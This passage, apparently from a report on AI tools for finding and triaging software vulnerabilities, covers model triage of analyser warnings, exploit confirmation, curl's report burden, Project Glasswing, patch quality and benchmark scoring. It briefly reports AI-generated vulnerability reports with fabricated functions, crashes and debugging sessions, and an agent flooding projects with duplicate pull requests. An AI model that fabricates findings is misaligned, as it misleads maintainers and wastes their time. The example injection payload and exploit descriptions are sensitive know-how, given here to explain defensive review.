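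The models could often spot a false assurance when asked to verify it. In its reviews, deepseek-chat openly disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When a separate prompt asked it only to verify each claim against the code, it rejected 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. Part of the remaining difference may arise because finding one check in the code refutes an alarm, while refuting an assurance requires establishing that no such check exists.

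Liu and Gao conclude that a system should verify an analyser's guarantees before a model relies on them, and that its alarms are the safer input. However, in the same checking exercise, deepseek-chat also rejected 45% of the true alarms, compared with 2% of the true assurances. A model that examines alarms closely can still reject correct ones, as GPT-5.5 did when it overruled Eva.

Telling the model to be sceptical did not reliably help. Rewording assurances as claims to verify raised detection under false assurances by 18 points on the first set of functions. On new functions, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be due to chance. Adding a separate step that checked the claims and showed the reviewing model the rejected ones worked better. On unseen functions, it raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%. The gain for qwen-plus was half as large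 and not statistically significant. The extra step doubles the number of model calls.

These results concern single functions, usually no longer than 150 lines, and most of the models ran with their reasoning mode off. An agent with access to the whole project might check more, but Codex had that access in the EVIDENT test and still dismissed real bugs as false warnings.

### When the model supplies the rules

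A model can also name sources and sinks before the analyser runs, as AdaTaint's does. *IRIS* (Li, Dutta and Naik, 2024) tested this approach with CodeQL on Java projects. CodeQL comes with hand-written lists for more than 360 Java library modules, but it still misses flaws that involve functions missing from those lists.

One such flaw was in cron-utils, a library for handling schedules. When a user's text isn't a valid schedule, the library puts that text into an error message and passes the message to a function that can run code embedded in it. An attacker can therefore run commands by submitting an invalid schedule. CodeQL missed the flaw because its lists lacked the necessary entries. IRIS found it as follows:

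1. CodeQL lists the outside functions that the project calls, and the public functions through which data can enter.
2. The model labels them as sources or sinks for one type of flaw, here code injection.
3. CodeQL searches the whole project for paths from those sources to those sinks. It found eight.
4. The model reads the code along each path and dismisses those it considers harmless. It dismissed five and kept the real one.

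On 120 known vulnerabilities in Java projects, IRIS with GPT-4 found 55 and CodeQL found 27. Average precision was about 15% for IRIS and 10% for CodeQL. These precision figures are lower limits, because the researchers counted every report other than the known flaw as false. When they examined 50 random reports from IRIS, they judged that 27 pointed to a possible way to attack the program. IRIS found fewer vulnerabilities when CodeQL's labels replaced some of the model's, with 36 found using the model's sources and CodeQL's sinks, and 24 using CodeQL's sources and the model's sinks.

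The small model DeepSeekCoder 7B found 52 vulnerabilities, nearly as many as GPT-4, so labelling does not seem to need a very strong model. The final filtering does seem to need one, since it improved the results of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the larger Llama model but worsened those of the smaller models.

In the second step, a missing label is worse than an unnecessary one, because it keeps CodeQL from looking for the flaw at all, while an unnecessary label only adds warnings to review. The fourth step carries the same risk as the other systems that let a model dismiss warnings.

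GPT-4 is now very old, and IRIS has since been extended. Its project page records support for seven more types of flaw in July 2025 and 93 new vulnerabilities in the benchmark a month later. The paper *QLCoder* (2025) criticises IRIS for depending on a limited set of query templates. Other systems, including QLCoder, let the model write whole CodeQL queries. *Less Is More* (2026) reports that QLCoder succeeded on 53.4% of cases in a version of the same benchmark. QLCoder did worse when its agent could compile and run queries without limit, because the agent overused the option. Better labels also cannot extend taint tracking to every fault. *ARQ* (2026) notes that most types of C and C++ vulnerability require reasoning about when memory is freed or which pointers refer to the same place, and taint rules do not capture either.

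### Confirming a fault by running it

A model that suspects a fault can write a test that triggers it. For the SQL injection at the start, the test would send `' OR '1'='1` and check whether the query returns the whole table. For the audio driver, it would send −(2³² − 17) while a memory checker checks for a write outside the array. If the test succeeds, it confirms the fault without relying on the model's reasoning.

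A test that confirms a fault has to start from something an attacker can actually do. Otherwise, a model could call an internal function with a null pointer and make it crash, even though the real program never calls it that way. The test can leave out any number of possible inputs, as long as it doesn't use an impossible one. EVIDENT's harness has to include every possible input because it is used to dismiss warnings, but it may also allow impossible ones. A warning that EVIDENT keeps is therefore not a confirmed bug, since the fault may occur only on impossible inputs.

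A failed test proves much less, because a different input might have worked. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examines a system that dismisses warnings when the test fails. The researchers ran Burp Suite, a scanner that sends attacks to a running website, on two practice sites with known flaws. The scanner made 91 detections and grouped them into about 30 alerts. Judging each alert as a whole threw out real detections along with false ones in the same group, so the researchers sent each request again separately and had a model judge the site's response.

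With its best prompt, this system removed 47.6% of the false alarms, but its final list contained only 62.1% of the 87 real flaws. If both percentages cover the full test, the scanner had found 70 real flaws and raised 21 false alarms, and the model discarded 16 of the real flaws while removing 10 of the false alarms. The requests were actually sent, but a model still judged the results by reading up to 4,096 characters of each response. For some flaws, ordinary software could do this instead, for example by planting a secret value in the database and checking whether an attack retrieves it.

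Some kinds of fault have no test that can settle the matter by itself:

- Missing permission checks and other errors of logic. A test can show that one user can read another's record, but not whether the designers meant the record to be public. Someone has to supply the rule first.
- Gaps in a specification. A test can show that two programs behave differently, but not that either is wrong.
- Weak cryptography. A program that uses predictable random numbers for its passwords runs normally. Demonstrating the harm takes a separate attack, which may be too expensive to carry out even when the design is unsafe.

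Some execution triggers a race condition, but the same test may trigger it once and then miss it thousands of times. Other faults appear only with particular hardware or optional settings that the tester may not have.

An analyser such as Eva cannot decide the first two kinds of fault either, because nobody has given it a condition *φ* to check. Either a model or a person has to judge them.

### When a model's verdict may be good enough

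Models can assess far more warnings than formal tools can, because they can give an opinion on any language and any kind of fault, even in code that doesn't compile. Du and colleagues could not test IRIS on Tencent's software because it relies on CodeQL, which needs a project that compiles in full. EVIDENT also needs a working build, along with simplified versions of kernel functions that its developers prepared in advance.

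The simpler systems are also faster and cheaper. The methods in the Tencent study took between 2 and 110 seconds per warning and cost at most $0.12. EVIDENT took about 10 minutes, mostly for Eva's analysis, and cost about $0.50 in model use. But letting the model decide whether a warning is false does not always make triage cheaper. Codex, which explored the source code freely, cost about $1.20 per warning.

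Whether the extra dismissals are worth the lost bugs depends on how common real bugs are. With *b* again the share of warnings that are real, let Δ*f* be the extra share of false alarms that a model-decided system removes, and Δ*r* the extra share of real bugs that it loses. Then:

false alarms avoided per bug lost = (1 − *b*)Δ*f* / (*b*Δ*r*)

With GPT-5.5, BugLens removed 15.6 percentage points more of the false alarms than EVIDENT, but it also lost 35 points more of the real bugs. In the test, 20% of the warnings were real bugs, so BugLens spared reviewers only 1.8 extra false alarms for each extra bug it lost. At Tencent's 10 to 20 minutes per review, that saves 18 to 36 minutes. Few teams would miss a memory error in a kernel to save that much time. If only 1% of the warnings were real and the rates stayed the same, BugLens would spare reviewers 44 extra false alarms for each extra bug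 lost, saving 7 to 15 hours. That could be a sensible trade for minor faults in less exposed software.

Even a team with little time would find only slightly more bugs by reading the shorter list. BugLens left 59 warnings, 26 of them real. EVIDENT left 98, 40 of them real, so a reviewer who read a random 59 of those would find about 24 real bugs, and the remaining bugs would still be on the list when the reviewer had time to go back. A team could therefore let the analyser dismiss the warnings it can prove false and use the model's verdicts to rank the rest. A wrong verdict would then delay the discovery of a bug instead of preventing it, provided that someone eventually reads the whole list.

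## What do human reviewers add, and what does review cost?

Reviewers decide whether a reported fault is a security problem, how serious it is, whether somebody has already reported it and whether the proposed fix works. Models now produce many reports of real faults, so reviewers spend less time rejecting made-up ones and more time on these decisions. Reviewing one report can take hours or days, and some projects receive more reports than their maintainers can handle.

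### Five decisions about one crash

Suppose a scanner reports that a program crashes if a line in its settings file is too long, and a test confirms the crash. A reviewer still has five questions to answer:

1. Who can write to the file? The answer is part of the threat model. It may be only the program's owner, or it may be any customer of a web service that accepts uploaded settings.
2. Is the crash a vulnerability or an ordinary bug? Owners gain nothing by crashing their own program, but a customer who can stop the service for everyone else has a weapon.
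3. How severe is it? A crash that ends one session matters less than one that stops the whole service.
4. Has anyone reported it already? Another report may describe the same mistake but blame a different function.
5. Does the fix work? A patch may miss another place where the program reads the same file, or reject long lines that users need.

The same code can be harmless on one computer and dangerous on another, so a model can't always answer the first three questions from the code alone.

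Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, describes how security reports are reviewed at curl, the download tool he founded. (A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.) Several of the security team's seven experienced maintainers usually looked at each report. They ran any code the reporter supplied and asked follow-up questions. If the flaw was real, they agreed on a severity with the reporter and drafted a first patch, partly to check that they had understood the problem. The initial assessment alone took from hours to several days.

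Maintainers who review a security report rely on the reporter to answer their questions. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) told Axios that many people who submit reports now lack the knowledge to answer (*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026). When that happens, the maintainers have to work out the answers themselves.

Removing duplicates takes time too, because different people run the same tools on the same code. An agent can also duplicate its own work. In *The Maintainer's Dilemma*, the developer spf13 describes leaving a coding agent called Jules running on two projects while he was on a cruise. It opened new pull requests (proposed changes to the code) every day because nobody had merged the earlier ones. He came home to more than 120, which contained roughly five distinct sets of changes. Jules had found real issues,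 but none of its changes was quite right.

### How curl's problem changed

In 2025, many of the AI-generated vulnerability reports that curl received were fabricated. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, an October talk, Stenberg (2026) describes one in which the supposedly faulty function did not exist, the crash had not happened, and the debugging session was made up. Fewer than one in 20 of the reports curl received in 2025 led to a confirmed vulnerability, according to CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review. On February 1, 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports.

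Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (October 2026) that fabrications had practically disappeared from curl's vulnerability reports by the spring. In the months before the post, curl received hundreds of reports, all made with some help from AI. He calls them typically accurate but much too long, and they often include a working demonstration of the fault.

The difficulty is now the number of reports. In September 2025, curl received three or four a week, but Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of October 24, 2026 mentions about ten new ones a day. If each took only three hours to review, 70 a week would occupy more than five people full-time. Good reports also take longer to review than bad ones because reviewers can't dismiss them at a glance.

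curl responded by moving most of this work into the open. Since October 26, it has asked people to post reports of low or medium severity on its public issue tracker, where anyone can help to assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, calls this part of a survival strategy and says that over 90% of submissions in recent years fell below high severity. The disadvantage is that attackers can read about these flaws before there is a fix. curl also cut the number of pull requests that one contributor can have open at a time to two, partly because some people were submitting changes that they did not seem to understand.

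### Forty-five claimed vulnerabilities

In early November, curl received a batch of reports from OSS-Scanner, a free Anthropic service. It uses several Claude models, including the security-focused Mythos, and sends maintainers proposed fixes, according to Gooding (2026), in *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*. The email announced 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

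| Verdict | Findings | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The scanner's precision was 91% counting all genuine bugs, but 11% counting only vulnerabilities. A vendor could truthfully advertise the higher figure, and it may be the relevant one for a project that wants better code. A security team with one day for urgent fixes needs to know the 11%.

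If the maintainers had applied the fix suggested in the one completely wrong finding, they would have introduced the vulnerability the fix was meant to remove.

The 11% partly reflects stricter requirements that curl had recently adopted for calling something a low-severity vulnerability. Even so, ordinary bugs made up only about 43% of curl's vulnerability reports earlier in the year. The scanner rated 44 of the 45 findings as low severity and one as medium, and curl reduced the one medium rating to low. The batch therefore provides little evidence of how well the scanner recognises serious flaws. Stenberg points out that human reporters also often confuse bugs with vulnerabilities.

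A few of the proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to analyse the long report and write the fix. On November 18, eleven of the bugs were still open. No user had ever complained about these problems, and Stenberg says curl may reconsider taking part if the findings remain so trivial.

Reviewing a scanner's findings cannot show what it missed. On August 24, Stenberg reported that Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security could find nothing more in curl. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, reports that within days the security company AISLE found six vulnerabilities in curl that received CVE entries. AISLE is promoting its own product, but Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, credits it with 35 published vulnerabilities in curl in about a year, more than any other group or individual has found, and says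 that a team of skilled people backed up the findings.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous to release generally, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. It also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, gives these figures for the open-source scans:

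| Stage | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| Candidate vulnerabilities | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Assessed by reviewers, from those 6,202 | 1,752 |
| Judged real | 1,587 (90.6% of those assessed) |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4% of those assessed) |

Six outside security firms did most of the assessment, and Anthropic did a small part. The reviewers reproduced each fault and reassessed its severity. For each confirmed vulnerability, they checked whether a fix already existed and wrote a report for the maintainers. They rejected 165 of the 1,752 findings. They also lowered the severity of another 493, nearly a third of the real ones, which kept hundreds of moderate flaws from reaching maintainers labelled as urgent.

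The 90.6% is the precision on the findings that reviewers assessed, and Anthropic does not explain how it chose them. If the choice was random, the 62.4% confirmed as high or critical would be accurate to within about 2 percentage points. But if reviewers started with the clearest cases, or with those that had working demonstrations, the share confirmed would probably be lower among the rest. Anthropic applies the 62.4% to all 6,202 findings to estimate nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities. If the 4,450 unassessed findings were confirmed at half that rate, the total would be about 2,500.

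The assessment also covered only findings that the model had rated high or critical, so it could show that the model had overrated a flaw's severity but not that the model had underrated one. Precision may be different for the 16,817 candidates with lower ratings, and most of the findings curl received in November were of that kind. Recall is unknown because nobody has a full list of the vulnerabilities in 1,000 projects.

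Maintainers had fixed few of the serious flaws by that date. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 of them, of which maintainers had patched 75. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed ones. It also sent 1,129 unchecked findings of all severities to maintainers who asked for them. Some other maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the vulnerabilities had been patched, that there was "something fishy about the data", and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem.

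Anthropic offers several explanations for the low number of patched flaws. Developers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and the programme was only weeks old. Some patches come without a public notice, so Anthropic may have missed them, and many maintainers were overloaded. The company says serious flaws take two weeks to patch on average, but this early figure probably leaves out the slow cases, which had no patch yet.

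Schneier's complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the details of unpatched flaws, since publishing them would help attackers. But it could disclose how it chose the 1,752 findings, and how the share of findings confirmed varied by project and reviewing firm, without exposing any flaws. Outsiders could then judge the estimate of 3,900.

### From thousands of findings to 99 reports

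In a pilot using Microsoft's scanning system, MDASH, GitHub and its owner Microsoft tried doing more of the work before contacting maintainers. Wolf and Cochran (2026) report in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* that the pilot turned thousands of raw findings into 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects.

A Taiwanese news article, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), describes a trial by Microsoft and GitHub on open-source projects. A Microsoft model scanned the code, and GitHub's security researchers removed duplicates. Seven people at a Microsoft lab then confirmed each problem by hand and worked out a fix before anyone contacted the project. The projects included the image-processing program ImageMagick and the networking library Netty. By November 15, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of the fixes had appeared in a release.

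If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than 5% of the raw findings became reports. Maintainers never had to read the rest. An ImageMagick maintainer said that just reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour. The share of findings reported doesn't measure the scanner's precision, because many of the others may have been duplicates.

The researchers spent an average of about two days on each project. Checking therefore took about an hour per finished report if that was one person's time, or nearly seven hours per report if all seven people worked for two days on each project. Microsoft paid for this work instead of the projects, and a volunteer project could not easily have afforded it.

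Maintainers had fixed 56% of the flaws in this pilot, compared with 14% of the serious ones that Anthropic had reported by May. The pilot's reports had been checked and included worked-out fixes, which may explain some of the difference. But the pilot was much smaller, and its six projects all belonged to a GitHub programme that funds open-source security.

### Does the patch repair the flaw?

A patch can stop the attack that a tester tried and still fail. Three possible patches for the SQL injection from the start show how:

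| Patch | Blocks `' OR '1'='1` | Closes the flaw | Keeps normal behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reject names that contain exactly that text | Yes | No, `' OR '2'='2` still works | Yes |
| Delete every apostrophe | Yes | Yes, for this kind of attack | No, O'Brien can't find her account |
| Send the name to the database separately from the command | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The dispute over how well AI systems write patches is largely about which outcomes to count. Wheeler sets out both sides in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, an OpenSSF guide. The password-manager company 1Password tested models on complex vulnerabilities, whose fixes had to change several files, functions or paths through the code. Only 26.0% of the attempts closed the flaw without materially changing the application's behaviour. In 53.9%, the flaw remained, the patch added a new one, or both. The remaining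 fifth presumably closed the flaw but changed the application's behaviour.

The security firm Trail of Bits objected that some of the prompts told the agents to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to test their work. 1Password also used the models' default reasoning settings instead of the highest ones. Trail of Bits excluded patches that seemed to come from the project's real fix and found that 86% of the rest (2,634 of 3,067) blocked the supplied exploit.

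The 86% corresponds to the first column of the table and the 26% to all three at once, so both can be right. Trail of Bits says its own figure is far too generous as a measure of successful repair. Its objections suggest that better instructions and settings would raise the 26%, but they don't show by how much. News reports tended to leave out that 1Password had tested only complex flaws.

Another 2026 test, PatchBench, used a wider variety of vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. It tried to prevent models from reusing memorised fixes, and checked whether each patch fixed the flaw itself, rather than just blocking the example attack, and left the program working. The best agent solved 59% of the 213 tasks, and every agent failed the same 67. For this kind of code, PatchBench is a better guide to what a maintainer can expect than either figure in the dispute.

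Whether a doubtful patch saves time depends on the flaw. 1Password argues that judging a complex patch takes at least as much understanding as writing a correct one, so reviewers would spend most of their time rejecting code. Wheeler expects AI to do much better on the many flaws that can be fixed in one place, where a reviewer can also check the patch quickly.

Trail of Bits sends patches with its reports, and its engineers also add tests. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (Trail of Bits, 2026) counted 37 merged patches on June 22. A later Trail of Bits tally, *Issues found*, lists 2,036 potential bugs in 70 codebases, with 466 fixes merged and 213 more proposed. It labels the other 1,357 "reported + confirmed", but that group is every report without a merged or proposed fix, since the three counts add up to 2,036. The group includes some reports that reviewers had closed, so it can't be used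 to calculate a confirmation rate.

### When reviewers are wrong

Reviewers miss real faults, as they did with the Android audio flaw and some of the BugLens bugs. They also disagree with one another. Two experts checked SpecLens's findings about mobile-network standards and accepted almost all of them. They rejected 12 findings between them, but agreed on only two of those rejections.

Even a careful reviewer's verdict depends on a standard that can change. Some flaws that curl would have called low-severity vulnerabilities earlier in the year now count as ordinary bugs, so a scanner's measured precision can fall even if the scanner hasn't changed. Stenberg invites outsiders to comment on curl's verdicts in *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026), and says the maintainers can reassess a verdict if someone argues convincingly against it.

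Reviewers may also rely too much on well-written reports. Stenberg's talk describes AI reports as "Polished, professional, often wrong about security". In the earlier example, a model kept 45 real faults and about 48 false alarms. Suppose a reviewer accepts 95% of the real faults and 10% of the false alarms. The final list then has a precision of 90%. If persuasive explanations raise that 10% to 40%, precision falls to 69%. Explanations that shorten a review are therefore useful only if the reviewer still catches the mistakes. These acceptance rates are assumptions, and neither Anthropic's update nor curl's figures include an error rate for reviewers.

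A second opinion helps most if the reviewer forms it before seeing the first. Two people who read the same confident explanation from a model may well make the same mistake, as repeated scans can.

Reviewers also can't correct a dismissal they never see. In the example, five real faults were among the 907 warnings the model had dismissed. A random check of 100 of these warnings would have about a 44% chance of finding at least one of the five. At the 10 to 20 minutes per warning that Tencent's reviewers needed, the check would take 17 to 33 hours.

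### The price of checking

A scan can cost far less than reading its results. Stenberg's talk quotes an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a 1.8-million-line application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, reviewing them would take 1,780 hours and cost $128,000. Each finding cost about 9 cents to produce and would cost $36 to check. The 30-minute figure looks assumed rather than measured, and Contrast Security sells security tools. Obvious false alarms would take less time, while curl's reports take hours or days.

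Let *s* be the cost of producing a finding, *v* the cost of reviewing it and *p* the share that reviewers confirm. Then:

cost per confirmed vulnerability = (*s* + *v*) / *p*

Using Contrast Security's cost figures, a confirmed vulnerability would cost about $40 at Glasswing's 90.6% precision and about $325 at curl's 11%. Making the scan free would save less than a dollar in either case. A team can save much more by improving precision or by making each report quicker to check, for instance with a short summary and a demonstration that runs on the first try.

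### Is review the bottleneck, and can software do it?

Anthropic says that progress on software security used to depend on how fast people could find vulnerabilities, and now depends on how fast they can verify, disclose and patch them. Sam Saffron, who helps run the forum software Discourse, had argued in *Your vibe coded slop PR is not welcome* (2025) that AI had made code in general easy to generate but not to review. Six authors writing for the Association for Computing Machinery say that better reports will not remove the review burden, because a person still has to assess the additional reports (Zorz, 2026, *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*).

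More money would help volunteer projects, but it does not guarantee that fixes keep up with new bug discoveries. Mythos was finding bugs faster than Microsoft could patch them, according to a ProPublica story that drew on a recording of a Microsoft meeting in May 2026 and was reprinted on Techdirt's *Doris Burke* page. In April alone, Mythos had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software.

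Maintainers name different steps as the bottleneck. Stenberg says that assessing a report takes hours or days, but that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw. A Netty maintainer in the MDASH pilot said the hard part is fixing. The two accounts are compatible, because Microsoft's researchers had already done the assessment for Netty, which left fixing as the bottleneck.

In a GitHub survey of more than 500 maintainers, 60% wanted AI to help sort and label incoming issues, and 30% wanted help with duplicates. Microsoft's MDASH already has more than 100 specialised agents, some of which validate findings, remove duplicates, build demonstrations and test patches, according to Neowin's *Microsoft unveils MDASH, a multi-model agentic AI system that beats Anthropic's Mythos*. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft is using AI to find Windows vulnerabilities before attackers do*,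 reports that Microsoft also uses MDASH on Windows to draft fixes and validate changes, without replacing its engineers.

The companies that build these systems still pay people to check the results. Seven researchers worked by hand on the MDASH pilot, and a researcher at GitHub's Security Lab checks every report from its AI audits, according to Zorz. This is good evidence that in late 2026 the companies do not trust automatic validation enough to vouch for its results without human review. It is weaker evidence that human review will always be necessary, since a company may also keep people involved to protect its relations with maintainers.

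The safest tasks to automate are those with a test. Software can run a demonstration attack and record whether the program crashes. To look for duplicates, it can apply the fix for one report and rerun the attack from another. If that attack no longer works, the two reports probably describe the same flaw, although one fix can sometimes close two flaws. Software can also run a project's existing tests on a patch, but they would catch the deleted apostrophe only if one of them used a name like O'Brien.

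The people responsible for a program have to decide who should be allowed to edit a settings file, or whether users can live with a change in behaviour, because testing can't settle those questions. But they can write each answer down once and have a tool apply it to every later report. Companies scanning their own code have an advantage because the same organisation can set the rules, accept the risk and release the fix. Anthropic reports that business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and attributes much of that speed to the customers owning the code.

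## What can evaluations of these tools show?

An evaluation shows how often a tool finds particular known flaws under particular conditions. It is weaker evidence of how well the tool will work on other code, because the score also depends on which flaws the testers knew about, how much code they gave the model, which reports they counted as correct and how many times they ran the tool. Changing one of these can alter a score more than changing the model, and can reverse a ranking.

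### RealVuln: what counts as a correct report

*RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) tested 15 scanners on 26 small Python web applications that contain deliberate flaws for teaching or security contests. The answer key lists 676 vulnerabilities and 120 traps, which look dangerous but are safe. A report counts as correct if it names the right file, an accepted type of flaw and a line within ten lines of the labelled code. The table shows seven of the scanners. Newer models have since replaced most of the models tested.

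| Scanner | Precision | Recall | F1 | F3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kolega.Dev | 39% | 81% | 52% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 50% | 61% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 49% | 60% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 46% | 58% | 48% |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | 93% | 26% | 41% | 28% |
| Semgrep | 21% | 18% | 19% | 18% |
| GitHub's SecLab agent, with GPT-5.4 | 61% | 8% | 14% | 8% |

The last two columns combine precision *P* and recall *R* in one formula:

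F_β = (1 + β²)*PR* / (β²*P* + *R*)

F1 weighs precision and recall equally, while F3 gives recall nine times the weight. Pellew and Raza, who work for Kolega.Dev, chose F3 as their main measure, which ranks their company's product first. By F1 it comes sixth, behind five general models. They disclose the conflict of interest and have published the labels, outputs and scoring code, so anyone can recalculate the ranking. They argue that recall matters more because a missed flaw can lead to a break-in, while a false alarm takes a few minutes to check. A team with little time for review might still prefer Sonnet's list, in which almost four out of five reports are correct.

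Under the matching rule, a report can earn credit for a flaw it doesn't describe, provided the type is right. The applications have about 20,000 lines in total, or one listed vulnerability for every 30 lines. If the flaws were evenly spread, about 70% of all lines would be within ten lines of one, so a report could match a flaw by chance. The rule also counts a report that matches nothing on the list as a false alarm, even if it describes a real flaw.

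Some labels are also debatable. An interface that requires no login counts as vulnerable even where the teaching application leaves it open on purpose. Because the applications average 26 flaws each, the test favours broad searches. GitHub's agent picks three to five kinds of threat per project and examines those closely, so it could not have found most of the flaws.

### Two versions of the same function

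Paired tests, like the one Sun and Meng used for DREA, show whether a model can recognise both safe and vulnerable code. The model judges the vulnerable and repaired versions of a function separately and gets credit only if both verdicts are right. A model that always answers "vulnerable" classifies 50% of the individual functions correctly, with perfect recall and an F1 score of 67%, but it gets 0% of the pairs right.

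Guessing does better than that. If a model flags every function with probability *p*, whatever the code, then:

*P*(pair correct) = *P*(pair reversed) = *p*(1 − *p*)

Flipping a coin gets both labels right in 25% of pairs and both wrong in another 25%. Subtracting the second figure from the first therefore gives random guessing a score of zero.

PrimeVul, the collection of C and C++ functions used by several studies discussed earlier, introduced this kind of test. Older collections had serious labelling errors, and models could score well on them by exploiting regularities in the data. Pellew and Raza cite a model whose F1 score was 68% on one older collection and 3% on PrimeVul. According to *AEGIS* (2026), the two versions in each of PrimeVul's 435 test pairs share at least 80% of their text. In 2024, GPT-4 got about 13% of the pairs right.

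Scores for single models have barely changed since. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (September 2026), Cichoń and Dmitruk gave seven models the same prompt on six sets of pairs. On PrimeVul, the models got 7 to 18% of pairs right. The next table compares four of the models with the two simple strategies on the largest set, 1,000 pairs from several sources.

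| Model or strategy | Both flagged | Both cleared | Correct | Reversed | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always "vulnerable" | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 67% |
| Coin flip | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82% | 5% | 11% | 2% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53% | 27% | 18% | 2% | 63% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 18% | 25% | 4% | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44% | 24% | 21% | 11% | 59% |

GPT-5.2 has the highest F1 score of the seven models, mainly because it flags almost everything as vulnerable. The small model Qwen3-8B correctly labels more pairs of vulnerable and fixed code than Claude Opus 4.8, but it also swaps the two labels in far more pairs, so Claude beats guessing by a larger margin. All four models usually give the vulnerable and fixed versions the same verdict.

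These results are too narrow to show that models have stopped improving at security review. Each model saw one function with no surrounding code, and some flaws can't be recognised that way. Nobody measured how well people do on the same pairs. The best result Cichoń and Dmitruk cite on PrimeVul's 435 pairs is 64%, from a multi-agent system that first works out how the code is supposed to behave.

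Paired tests also allow a shortcut. In 87.5% of the 1,000 pairs, the repaired function is longer, because most fixes add a check. A tool shown both versions side by side could pick out the vulnerable one in most pairs just by choosing the shorter function.

### SEC-bench Pro: finding a flaw and triggering it

In *SEC-bench Pro*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 344 known vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and in V8 and SpiderMonkey, which run JavaScript in Chrome and Firefox. An agent received the source code, the files to examine, the type of flaw and the kind of crash to expect. It had 90 minutes to write an input that triggered the flaw.

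| Model | V8 | SpiderMonkey | Linux | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 48% | 44% | 77% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% | 25% | 53% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22% | 28% | 39% | 31% |
| GLM-5 | 2% | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2% | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% |

Claude reached the time limit on 208 of the 344 tasks. On the tasks it finished, it had a higher success rate than GPT-5.5 for all three programs, but those were probably the easier tasks. The comparison also leaves out Anthropic's stronger models, because safeguards blocked them from this kind of work in the researchers' set-up.

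Newer models score much higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 79.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.4% for GPT-6 Astra. These are the company's own figures, based on each model's best score at any effort setting. According to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*, OpenAI reported 63.1% for GPT-5.5 in June, compared with 58.4% in the paper. The set-up alone can apparently change a score by about 5 points, so it is safer to measure OpenAI's progress from 63.1%.

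### Who decides whether the agent succeeded

A crash does not prove that an agent found the right flaw, because its input may have triggered a different one. Lee and colleagues compared three automatic graders with their own manual review. These are the numbers of V8 tasks, out of 103, that each method counted as solved:

| Grading method | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The vulnerable version crashes | 58 | 42 |
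| The vulnerable version crashes and the repaired one exits cleanly | 18 | 17 |
| A language model judges the evidence | 49 | 23 |
| Manual review | 49 | 23 |

The lenient first rule nearly doubles Claude's score, while the strict second rule makes the two models look equal. Across all models and programs, the strict rule rejected 204 of 464 genuine successes, often because the repaired version ended with a harmless error or still crashed from a related bug. The model judge, which also had the results from the latest version of the program, had a precision of 99.1% and a recall of 97.2% against manual review.

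A model judge can do worse when it has only another model's text to read. Cichoń and Dmitruk had three judges read the written analyses in their test. Two almost always agreed with the verdict stated in the analysis, but the third often read "not vulnerable" as "vulnerable", which cut GPT-5.2's share of correct pairs from 11.1% to 6.4%.

The ground truth in SEC-bench Pro was also incomplete. The agents found three real flaws that were not among the 344, including an escape from V8's protective sandbox for which Google paid $20,000. A test that treats every finding not on its list as false would have counted that escape as a false alarm, much as Snyk's test gave no credit for flaws that Snyk's product had missed.

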